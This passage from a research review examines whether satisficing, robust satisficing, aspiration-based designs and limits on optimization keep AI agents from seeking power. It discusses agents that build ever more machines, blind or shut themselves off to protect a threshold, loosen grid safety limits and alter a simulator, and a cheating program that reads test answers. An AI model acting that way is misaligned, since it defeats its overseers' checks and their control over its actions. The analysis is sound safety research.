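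The argument is stronger against a robust satisficer, because such an agent ranks acceptable plans by their margin for error. Suppose the agent that needs 10 units could hand the job to a maximizer it expects to make 1,000. If its estimates for the two plans are equally error-prone, using the maximizer has a robustness of 0.99, compared with 0.5 for building two machines. The agent would prefer to build two machines only if it thought its estimate for the maximizer was about twice as error-prone. A reader of Armstrong's post also pointed out that the maximizer might carry on unsupervised after the satisficer had met its goal.

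Armstrong's agent has another weakness because its target applies to an average. It would accept a gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips, since the expected number is 10. An agent that counted at most 9 paperclips in each outcome would reject the gamble, but it would be maximizing a capped utility and would have the same reason as before to keep building machines.

### Power-seeking under many decision rules

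A modest rule can also produce an ambitious agent without self-modification. Turner and others had earlier shown that, roughly, for most goals the optimal course keeps the agent's options open, and so avoids death or shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend this result by showing that the tendency doesn't depend on optimality.

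They illustrate the idea with the video game *Pac-Man*. If Pac-Man goes one way, a ghost kills him. If he goes the other way, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximizer prefers death in two of the six possible orders and survival in the other four. Swapping the utility of death with that of either fruit turns each order that favors death into one that favors survival.

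Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule "retargetable" when changing its settings, such as the utilities here, can redirect its choices in this way. Suppose that every setting that leads to a result in set A has *n* variants that lead to set B instead, and that all these variants are distinct. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the game, *n* is 2. They don't assume that the agent maximizes anything. Even an agent that chooses an outcome at random satisfies the condition, though one that makes the same choice whatever its settings does not.

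Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends this to any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, including a satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes that meet its threshold. The table shows what several agents would do under the six orders. The satisficer accepts any utility of at least 5. The robust satisficer has a target of 4. It gives each fruit an error weight of 10 and death an error weight of 1 because it can predict death much more reliably.

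| Agent | Orders in which death is likelier | Ties | Orders in which survival is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Satisficer | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Robust satisficer | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The satisficer never favors death, although it is often indifferent. The robust satisficer favors death in four of the six orders, because its choice depends on error weights as well as utilities. Turner's general result therefore doesn't automatically cover robust satisficing. An agent could prefer shutdown if shutdown met its target and the agent found it much more predictable than the other options. With equal error weights, however, the robust satisficer makes the same choices as the maximizer.

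It is debatable how much such counts reveal about real agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the earlier theorem and thinks many of his objections apply to its successors. He argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so counting rearrangements of those values reveals little about what it will do. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most goals would then favor entering Dreamland. If agents really entered it, designers could easily make them safe. But if a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland like shutdown, the number of states it can reach doesn't determine what it prefers.

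The machine example doesn't depend on counting possible goals, because the agent has one fixed goal and extra machines serve it. But Thorstad also distinguishes an agent that finds power useful from one that wants power enough to accept catastrophic harm to get it, and that distinction does apply here. He finds money useful, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent that gained only 0.0001 from its next machine would give up that gain for almost anything else it valued. The simple robust satisficer values nothing else, which is a reason to change its requirements.

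### Three possible repairs

A designer could try to keep the agent from building machines endlessly by setting a required level of robustness, giving the target an upper limit, or limiting side effects. The next table shows how the last two affect the agent's robustness. It assumes that each machine is estimated to cause 1 unit of pollution, that the agent is allowed to cause at most 5, and that pollution can exceed its estimate by the same fraction α by which output can fall short.

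| Machines | At least 10 units | 8 to 12 units | 8 to 12 units, discarding any excess | At least 10 units, pollution at most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |

#### Stop at a required level of robustness

If the designer requires a robustness of 0.5, the agent needs only two machines, but it needs ten for 0.9 and a hundred for 0.99. The designer therefore has to decide how much error is worth guarding against. Ben-Haim leaves that decision to human judgment.

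The requirement allows the agent to stop at two machines but doesn't make it stop, since a hundred machines also have a robustness of at least 0.5. The designer could also require the agent to use as few machines as possible. The agent would then use exactly two, but it would have a new quantity to minimize, and the plan with the fewest machines may do harm that the number of machines doesn't reflect.

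The agent may also be unsure whether it has met the requirement. Suppose it has built two machines but miscounts them one time in a hundred. An independent second count reduces the chance of error to one in 10,000, and a third reduces it to one in a million. An agent that wants to be as sure as possible could keep checking forever, using more and more resources to reduce a tiny chance of error. Armstrong had this in mind when he wrote that an agent with a bounded utility might "obsessively count" its paperclips.

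A required confidence level of 98 percent would let the agent stop after one count, since it estimates that it miscounts only one time in a hundred. But the agent could then ask how sure it is of that estimate. However many such requirements the designer adds, the agent has to accept the last one without further margin, much as Simon's satisficer accepts its first good plan.

The wording of the stopping rule matters. A reply under Armstrong's post considers an agent that, once its expected utility reaches the threshold, must never let it fall below again. Such an agent could immediately blind itself or switch itself off so that bad news could never lower its estimate.

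#### Use a two-sided target

If the agent needs between 8 and 12 units, one machine that should make 10 has a robustness of 0.2, because a shortfall of 20 percent leaves exactly 8. The best estimate for two machines is 20 units, which is above the range, so the agent rejects them. An upper limit also weakens Armstrong's argument. One of his readers suggested a utility of 1 for having between 8 and 11 paperclips and 0 otherwise, and argued that an agent with this utility would refuse to become a paperclip maximizer, because the maximizer would make too many. Armstrong replied that this agent already maximizes a bounded utility, which is true, but that utility gives it no reason to make more than 11 paperclips.

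The agent may still want spare capacity, however. If it can discard whatever it makes beyond 12 units, *n* machines meet the target as long as the shortfall is at most 1 − 0.8/*n*. That limit is 0.6 for two machines and 0.92 for ten, so the agent again prefers to keep adding machines. A designer could apply the upper limit to the number of machines or to total production, including discarded units, but the agent might find another way to widen its margin, such as stockpiling parts or taking control of its suppliers.

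Keeping a variable within a range can also be an ambitious task. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximize, gives the example of asking a powerful system to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. The range rules out extreme temperatures, but an agent that had to make sure the world stayed within it could need a lot of control over people's decisions.

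#### Count side effects in the requirement

When the agent must also keep pollution to at most 5 units, its robustness with *n* machines is the smaller of 1 − 1/*n* (for output) and 5/*n* − 1 (for pollution). Adding machines raises the first and lowers the second. The two are equal at three machines, where robustness is 0.67, and a fourth machine reduces it to 0.25. The agent therefore stops at three without a separate rule limiting the number of machines.

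The stopping point depends on the limit. If the designer allowed 199 units of pollution, the agent would build a hundred machines. It could also build filters so that more machines fit under the limit, unless the designer counted the effects of the filters too.

The repair covers only the effects that someone has listed. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that an agent that had to meet hundreds of requirements at once would find it hard to ruin anything else, because the things people care about tend to be connected. That is plausible for everyday harms, but an agent under pressure to meet every listed requirement may cause harms the list omits. Maier and colleagues add that developers can't just tell an agent not to seek resources or protect itself, because nobody knows how to define those behaviors precisely in an objective. Even with a good definition, training might not produce an agent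 that followed it.

### Agents with aspirations

SatisfIA's designs take the second and third repairs further by dropping the idea that more is better. Jobst Heitzig leads the project, which is hosted at PIK, an institute in Potsdam, Germany. The project began publishing its ideas in a series of posts, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024). According to SatisfIA, a satisficer still has an objective that it would in principle like to increase, but it stops early. An aspiration-based agent instead has a set of acceptable values for one or more measured quantities.

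Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give a method for agents that take many actions in sequence. The aspiration applies to the expected total of each quantity over the whole task. The difficulty is turning this overall requirement into one for each action and the situation that follows it, without ever requiring the impossible.

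Suppose an agent has two days and aspires to make 10 units in total, on average. On the first day, it runs a machine that makes 4 or 8 units with equal probability. On the second day, it can choose a setting that makes 0, 4 or 10 units.

1. The agent works backwards to find which averages it can reach. By randomizing between settings, it can average anything from 0 to 10 on the second day. The first day adds an average of 6, so the total can average anything from 6 to 16.
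2. It locates the aspiration in this range. Ten lies 40 percent of the way from 6 to 16.
3. After the first day, it takes the point 40 percent of the way along the second day's range, which is 4. It now aspires to make 4 more units on average, whether the machine made 4 or 8.
4. On the second day, it picks any mixture of settings that averages 4.

The average total is ½ · (4 + 4) + ½ · (8 + 4) = 10. In a longer task, the agent would repeat these steps after every action. When the aspiration is a range instead of a single number, the agent shifts a copy of it to each action and each following situation, and shrinks any copy that doesn't fit.

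#### What the agent can do with its freedom

Several mixtures of settings average 4 units on the second day. The agent could always choose the setting for 4 units, for a total of 8 or 12. It could also choose the setting for 10 units 40 percent of the time and make nothing otherwise, in which case the total could be as low as 4 or as high as 18. An aspiration-based agent can choose among these mixtures to satisfy other criteria while still meeting its aspiration, but a maximizer with a single best policy has no such choice.

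In Dima and colleagues' method, the agent first picks a candidate action by any criterion. It then finds other actions that pull the average back towards the aspiration, and gives the candidate the highest probability at which the average still meets the aspiration. If the candidate is to stay idle on the second day and the agent compensates with the setting for 10 units, it can stay idle 60 percent of the time.

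They suggest several criteria for choosing among candidates. The agent could prefer actions that make the total less variable, or that resemble a default policy learned from people. It could also avoid situations with a high "disordering potential", where it could make the future very unpredictable, whether through malfunction or on purpose. This last criterion is loosely related to power-seeking, because an agent with little control over its surroundings can't disorder them much.

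These criteria are also imperfect proxies, so Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimizing any of them. They propose choosing actions at random, with higher probabilities for those that score well. As with a quantilizer, the hope is that a random acceptable action is unlikely to be one of the few especially harmful ones.

#### What the method guarantees

Dima and colleagues prove that their method fulfills any aspiration that some policy could fulfill. They also show that each decision is quick, because the computation grows in proportion to the number of available actions and only polynomially with the number of measured quantities. Before making these decisions, the agent has to find a few reference policies that mark out what it can achieve. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long that search takes, but their experiments suggest that the number of rounds grows in proportion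 to the number of measured quantities.

When a task involves several quantities, an aspiration can express it without stating how much of one quantity is worth giving up for another. For example, the task might be to buy a total of 10 apples and oranges for at most 1 euro per item. An aspiration can also set a minimum probability for a good event and a maximum probability for a bad one, so it can include known side effects directly.

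The proof assumes that the number of situations is finite, that the agent can't return to any of them, and that it knows the probability of every consequence of its actions. The proof also covers only averages. In the two-day example, the mixture of 0 and 10 units fulfills the aspiration exactly on average, but the total is between 8 and 12 only 30 percent of the time.

Assuming known probabilities removes the problem that robust satisficing was meant to solve. An aspiration-based agent that wants an average of 10 units can build one machine and has no reason to build a second. But if the machine makes 20 percent less than the agent's model predicts, the agent gets 8 units despite the guarantee. A designer could require the agent to fulfill its aspiration under every error in its model up to some fixed size. If the agent instead maximized the size of the error it could withstand, it would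 again have a reason to build spare machines.

With a single quantity, the agent still has to work out how to maximize it, even though it doesn't aim to, because the reference policies are the ones with the lowest and highest expected totals. An agent with a one-sided aspiration, such as at least 10 units on average, starts out as a kind of satisficer. Dima and colleagues note that as its aspirations narrow, they can acquire upper limits below what the agent could achieve, so it avoids maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would.

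### Limiting the optimizer instead of the goal

If an agent can pursue a modest goal by drastic means, developers might do better to limit how hard or how well it can search. Maier and colleagues argued for such a limit in 2025, using recent theorems about the gap between the proxy the agent optimizes and the developer's true goal. If the true goal takes more extreme values than the gap does, selecting for a high proxy value still tends to produce good results. If the gap takes more extreme values, further selection becomes useless and then harmful.

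The theorems cover particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues expect the harmful case for general-purpose AI because a proxy for human preferences leaves so much out. They also assume that strongly optimized agents will tend to acquire resources and resist correction, which Thorstad disputes.

They suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it can't optimize beyond a certain point. But nobody can tell whether a given margin is wide enough without knowing the turning point in advance. Their argument supports optimizing less in general more clearly than it supports any particular limit.

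Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They compare two agents that know nothing about what their designer wants. The first also knows nothing about its environment, so it behaves like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second knows its environment perfectly and maximizes an arbitrary objective, so it may rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two agents' levels of performance.

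They then ask how much information an objective must contain for a highly capable agent to maximize it safely. Their lower bound on this information grows as it becomes harder for the agent to bring about any particular outcome, because the objective must cover more alternatives. For an agent that writes and runs software, they estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. In their example, an agent manages an energy grid and gets rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

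The result applies to satisficing because it covers any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. A reward of 1 for meeting a target and 0 for missing it is such an objective, and it contains very little information. Under the result's assumptions, setting a modest target wouldn't make a highly capable agent safe.

The main theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good does not help predict the value of similar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Human preferences are probably more regular than that. Thorstad argues that current language models already understand morality well enough to avoid many crude mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and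 explained why. A model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of what an agent would do, but they suggest that an AI system can learn about one outcome from others.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called "Goldilocks' Law". They penalize the agent for departing from policies that use no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. However little information an objective is allowed to contain, some objective and penalty strength let the agent do better, on average, than those policies alone. The theorem requires that the policies sometimes differ in how well they would really perform. It shows that a useful middle setting exists for a suitable objective, but not for every objective, and it provides no method for finding that setting.

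Both theorems assume that the designer specifies the objective once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could do better by asking about outcomes it is unsure of and updating its objective as it receives feedback. The agent with the machines, for example, could ask after the second one whether anybody wants a third. The answer would help only if the agent gave it more weight than the extra robustness.

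## What do tests of robust satisficing show?

Researchers have tested robust satisficing on investments, inventory, pricing and the weighting of language models. It usually does better than choosing whatever looks best on the data, and sometimes better than other robust methods. The experiments below all use fragility, the rate at which a result can miss its target as the data move away from the estimate, so they provide little evidence about info-gap robustness. They also assume that the decision-maker knows how to score an outcome and is unsure only about the data, which is a different problem from the one an agent with a faulty proxy faces.

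### Decisions from small samples

Long and colleagues ran two simulations to compare their model with distributionally robust optimization, which fixes a radius instead of a target. In the first, an investor divides money among ten stocks after seeing 30 or 300 days of returns. The investor wants a high average return but also a limit on the average loss on the worst 5 percent of days. Long and colleagues solved the problem for many targets and many radii, then scored each portfolio on 10,000 new simulated days.

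With 30 days of data and a loss limit of 10 percent of capital, the portfolio that looked best on past data lost an average of 25 percent on its worst new days. Robust satisficing did better than the radius method here, often losing less on the worst days for the same average return. With 300 days of data and the same limit, the two methods performed about equally.

Some of this gain may come from simple diversification, since the model favors an equal split among the stocks when the investor's requirements allow one. Long and colleagues cite a 2009 study that compared the equal split with 14 investment models on seven sets of real data and found that none of the models consistently beat it. The simulated stocks have average daily returns of 2 to 20 percent, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to real markets.

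In the second simulation, a retailer with only five past demand records orders stock for 20 stores before knowing the demand. Afterwards it can move stock between stores or place emergency orders at three times the price. For the same spending on advance orders, robust satisficing had a lower average total cost than the radius method, and lower costs at the 90th and 95th percentiles. Long and colleagues report similar results for demand drawn from other distributions.

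The radius method might be able to produce the same orders, since Wang and colleagues proved that the two methods can share a family of solutions. But Long and colleagues found that costs changed smoothly with the target and rapidly within a small range of radii, so an analyst who tries only a few radii could miss the best orders.

They also raised the largest possible demand at each store from 40 units to more than 200. The range of radii that worked well changed greatly, but the range of targets, stated as a ratio to the estimated optimum, stayed about the same. This supports their claim that a target is easier to choose than a radius. It doesn't show that a user would choose well, because they compared whole ranges of settings on the test data, whereas a user has to pick one setting in advance.

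In both simulations, the new data came from the same distribution as the past records. The results therefore show that robust satisficing can protect against small samples, but the simulations did not test whether it can protect against a change in the world.

### Decisions from forecasts

Sim and colleagues compared their fortified model with a method that fits the same regression and chooses the option with the highest estimated reward. The fortified model protects a second "guarding target" against errors in the regression.

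Their first test used the prices of 27 Bordeaux vintages from 1952 to 1980 and each year's weather. In each of 100 rounds, they fitted the regression to 22 vintages and invested in the other five. The comparison method was to put all the money into the wine with the highest predicted return. In one round this was the 1962 vintage, which brought in 2.17 for each unit spent. An equal split among the five wines, which robust satisficing selects when its target is low enough, would have brought in 2.25.

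Over all the rounds, one setting of the fortified model raised the average return by more than 2 percent and lowered its standard deviation by 13 percent. This setting had a first target equal to the estimated optimum and a guarding target at 90 percent of it. Sim and colleagues found it by comparing many settings on the held-out wines, so an investor choosing one in advance might do less well. They also had no purchase prices, so they set each wine's cost at random between 30 and 60 percent of its actual selling price. Because no wine could lose money, the test can't show whether the method avoids disastrous choices.

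The second test used sales of skin-care products by an international cosmetics company. Sim and colleagues fitted a model of demand to 3,055 records and treated it as the truth. Each method then set prices for four products using only 50 to 250 of the records. The fortified model's prices brought in more revenue in 20 of 25 combinations of product group and sample size. Revenue was 4.30 percent higher on average, and 13.90 percent higher in the best case, which had only 50 records. The advantage generally shrank with more records.

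In this experiment, ridge regression, which shrinks the estimated coefficients, predicted demand more accurately than ordinary regression but led to lower revenue on average, so better predictions don't always lead to better decisions. However, the "true" demand and the model that each method fitted were both linear, so the test covers errors in the coefficients but not a mistake about the form of the relationship. It also compares robust satisficing with a method that makes no allowance for error, so it doesn't show that a target works better than a radius.

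Zhao and colleagues, who measure fragility around a black-box forecast, compared their framework with stronger alternatives. In one simulated task, the decision-maker fills a limited space with divisible goods. The framework achieved 23.2 to 97.7 percent more value than two robust methods that build their sets of possible outcomes from similar past cases or from clusters of cases. It protected against error more efficiently than those methods, but its average result was still slightly below that of simply trusting the forecast, which offers no protection.

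Zhao and colleagues also applied their framework to stock planning at an online grocer, using real sales data and deep-learning forecasts. They report better reliability and lower costs, and advise users to improve the forecast first. They found that adjusting the error scale from case to case can make results worse when the model that predicts the errors is noisy. This matters for info-gap theory too, because an agent that estimates its error weights badly may do worse than one that treats all its estimates as equally reliable.

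### A bound for shifted data

A decision-maker who plans with one distribution and acts under another needs a guarantee that allows for the difference. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive one for both methods. They measure how much worse a decision does after the shift than the best decision available there. For robust satisficing, they prove that with high probability

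excess loss ≤ *k* · size of shift + ε + change in best achievable loss + sampling error.

Here *k* is the fragility and ε is the tolerance, the amount by which the target exceeds the lowest estimated loss. The third term, which is the same for every method, is the best achievable loss before the shift minus the best achievable loss after it. The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records.

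A looser target can therefore lower *k*, which makes the decision less sensitive to the shift, but it also adds loss through ε. An earlier bound, from *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024), only got worse as the target loosened, so it offered no reason to accept a looser one.

Suppose the loss can rise by at most 10 for each unit of shift. If we ignore the last two terms, the bound for a method that simply minimizes estimated loss is 10 times the shift. A robust satisficer with a fragility of 6 and a tolerance of 10 has a bound of 6 times the shift plus 10. After a shift of 5, the minimizer's bound is 50 and the robust satisficer's is 40, which favors the robust satisficer. After a shift of 1, the bounds are 10 and 16, which favors the minimizer. The bounds are equal at a shift of 2.5, so the user has to judge whether a larger shift is likely enough to justify the tolerance.

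A lower bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss, however. Li and colleagues give an example in which the decision-maker chooses a number *x* between 0 and 1, and the loss is the distance between *x* · *z* and 1. In the past, *z* was always 1, so the choice that looks best is *x* = 1. With a tolerance of 0.2, the robust satisficer chooses 0.8. The table shows what happens if *z* changes.

| New value of *z* | Loss if *x* = 1 | Loss if *x* = 0.8 |
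|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 |

The robust choice helps if *z* rises by 0.5 and hurts if *z* falls by 0.5. Distributionally robust optimization with any radius below 1 also yields *x* = 1, so it gives no extra protection here.

To bound the damage from a shift, distributionally robust optimization counts only the part of the shift beyond the radius, at the full rate, while robust satisficing counts the whole shift at the lower rate *k*. In the earlier example, after a shift of 5, the part of the bound that depends on the shift is 30 for robust satisficing. For distributionally robust optimization, it is 0 if the radius is at least 5, but 40 if the radius is only 1. Distributionally robust optimization also has its own penalty, which grows with the radius.

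Li and colleagues conclude that distributionally robust optimization has the advantage when the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, and that robust satisficing can have the advantage when the user knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size. They checked this in simulations of a two-product stocking problem, then returned to supplying a network of stores, this time with demand that rises after the retailer has planned. When advance orders were cheap and the retailer greatly underestimated the rise, robust satisficing had the lower total cost. As advance orders became more expensive, its advantage shrank, and it eventually did worse if the retailer had overestimated the rise.

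These comparisons give the user some information about the shift. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning is generally impossible if the shift is arbitrary and the user knows nothing beyond the original data. This limits the method's appeal under deep uncertainty, because a user who knows nothing about the coming change can still calculate a fragility but has no good way to decide how much tolerance to accept.

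### Combining language models

Researchers have also adapted robust satisficing to machine learning. In 2023, Ruan and colleagues applied it to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts in a sequence of situations, and Saday and colleagues applied it to Bayesian optimization, which searches for good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or money.

*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* presents a test with eight language models of between about 4 and 24 billion parameters. Each model assigns probabilities to the possible labels for a text, and the method takes a weighted average of these probabilities. To find the weights, it repeatedly calculates the loss on each label, finds the mix of labels that the current weights handle worst relative to its distance from the original mix, and adjusts the weights to do better on that mix.

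Two of the tasks were rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale (SST-5) and sorting questions into six types (TREC). The researchers gradually increased the share of test cases with the label that the models found hardest, until every case had that label. The table compares the accuracy of robust satisficing, in percent, with that of several alternatives at the two extremes. "Average-loss weights" are the weights with the lowest average loss on the training data.

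| Method | SST-5, no shift | SST-5, hardest label only | TREC, no shift | TREC, hardest label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New satisficing method | 48.0 | 36.3 | 77.6 | 72.0 |
| Distributionally robust weights | 50.0 | 32.5 | 77.5 | 69.9 |
| Average-loss weights | 52.9 | 28.3 | 78.5 | 67.1 |
| Earlier satisficing method | 52.8 | 28.8 | 78.5 | 66.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B alone | 48.8 | 35.2 | 70.6 | 70.0 |

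Compared with average-loss weights, the new method was 4.9 points less accurate on the film reviews when there was no shift and 8.0 points more accurate under a complete shift, the most severe one. It was still behind when 31 percent of the test cases had been replaced by the hardest label, and ahead at 45 percent. If the only possibilities were no shift and a complete shift, a user who cared about average accuracy should choose the new method only if the probability of a complete shift was at least 38 percent. For the question task, that threshold is about 16 percent. The user can set a target instead of stating a probability, but whether the target is a good one still depends on how likely the shift is.

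Much of the gain on the film reviews may come from relying on models whose accuracy is stable. GPT-OSS-20B alone did slightly better than the whole ensemble when there was no shift and only 1.1 points worse under a complete shift. Averaged over all levels of shift, the ensemble scored 40.3 percent and the best single model 39.9 percent. The ensemble had a clearer advantage on the question task, with 74.1 percent against 71.3 percent.

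The choice of target probably matters as much as the method. The researchers chose the loosest target they could solve for in each task, which suits a severe shift. The earlier satisficing method had a fixed target, 10 percent above the loss of the average-loss weights, and barely improved on those weights. When the researchers tried stricter targets on the film reviews, the new method fell behind distributionally robust weights under severe shift. The researchers also kept the rival methods' settings fixed across tasks, so tuning those methods carefully might have narrowed the gap.

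The shift in these two tasks was also a change in how common each label is, the only kind of change that the method's measure of fragility considers. The researchers therefore tested the method on two shifts that were more natural. In detecting toxic online comments, the new method was right 59.7 percent of the time on the demographic group where it did worst, while distributionally robust weights were right 57.7 percent of the time on their worst group. In sorting news headlines from 2016 to 2018 with weights fitted to earlier years, the new method scored 78.8 percent and the next best methods 78.4 percent. These gains are smaller, but they suggest that the method can help with changes it wasn't built for.

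The last experiment changed the inputs instead of the labels. The models had to find one letter among 500 meaningless tokens (the units of text that models process). The researchers fitted the weights with the letter at the end and tested them with the letter in the middle. The new method beat average-loss weights by 6.6 points and distributionally robust weights by 5.0. The researchers had replaced one of the usual eight models because it was already good at the task, so the result applies to a pool of models that are mostly weak at it.

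### Data shift and reward error

In all these experiments, the score is right but the data are uncertain. The retailer knows what an emergency order costs, and the researchers know the correct label of each film review. When an agent searches for errors in its own reward, the score itself is wrong for some actions. Protection against data shift doesn't help with a wrong score and can make the problem worse.

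Suppose an agent's reward is the percentage of tests that its program passes. The agent expects 20 percent of the tests to be unusual and the rest ordinary. An honest program passes all the ordinary tests and 60 percent of the unusual ones, for an expected score of 92. A cheating program reads the expected answers from the test files, so it is useless to anyone who wants the task done. It passes 91 percent of each kind of test, because it sometimes fails to find the file.

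A maximizer chooses the honest program, because 92 is more than 91, but a robust satisficer with a target of 90 chooses the cheating one. The honest program misses the target if more than 25 percent of the tests are unusual, while the cheating program meets it with any mix of tests. The cheating program therefore has a fragility of zero, and info-gap theory would also rank it first. An exploit that controls the score is often insensitive to the circumstances that make honest work difficult, so a rule that rewards insensitivity can favor the exploit.

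The agent could avoid this by also protecting against errors in the reward, for example by assuming that the test score may be far too high for unfamiliar programs. But it would then depend on an error model that these experiments don't test.

Good performance on a data shift that a researcher chose is weak evidence about errors that an agent's own search selects. In a data-shift experiment, the researcher applies the same shift to every method. An agent that searches for a high reward helps choose which errors it encounters, and the more plans it considers, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a flaw in the reward. If one plan in 10,000 exploits such a flaw, an agent that considers eight random plans has less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding one, while an agent that considers 100,000 will almost certainly find one.

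The small-sample experiments come somewhat closer to this problem. In them, robust satisficing reduced losses from the optimizer's curse, so it can help when optimization exploits errors in an estimate. But those errors came from chance and shrank with more data, and in the pricing experiment the method's advantage tended to shrink as the sample grew. More data doesn't reduce a flaw in the reward if the same flawed reward scores the new data.

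The ensemble study chooses weights by the squared error of the predicted probabilities but judges the results by accuracy. These two measures usually improve together, and with only eight model weights to adjust, the method has little opportunity to improve one at the expense of the other. None of the studies deliberately gives an agent a wrong reward, and none compares robust satisficing with a quantilizer.

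Carey's experiments with quantilizers were better designed for this question, because the agents pursued a proxy reward and Carey scored them on a separate true reward. A similar test of robust satisficing would fix the target and the error measure in advance, then let the agent search more and more widely. If robust satisficing protects against reward error, the agent's true reward should not fall as the search widens, even where a maximizer's does. The test should also include a quantilizer, and this comparison would be most informative with error measures that don't use a base distribution, since otherwise robust satisficing and quantilizing can choose the same policy.
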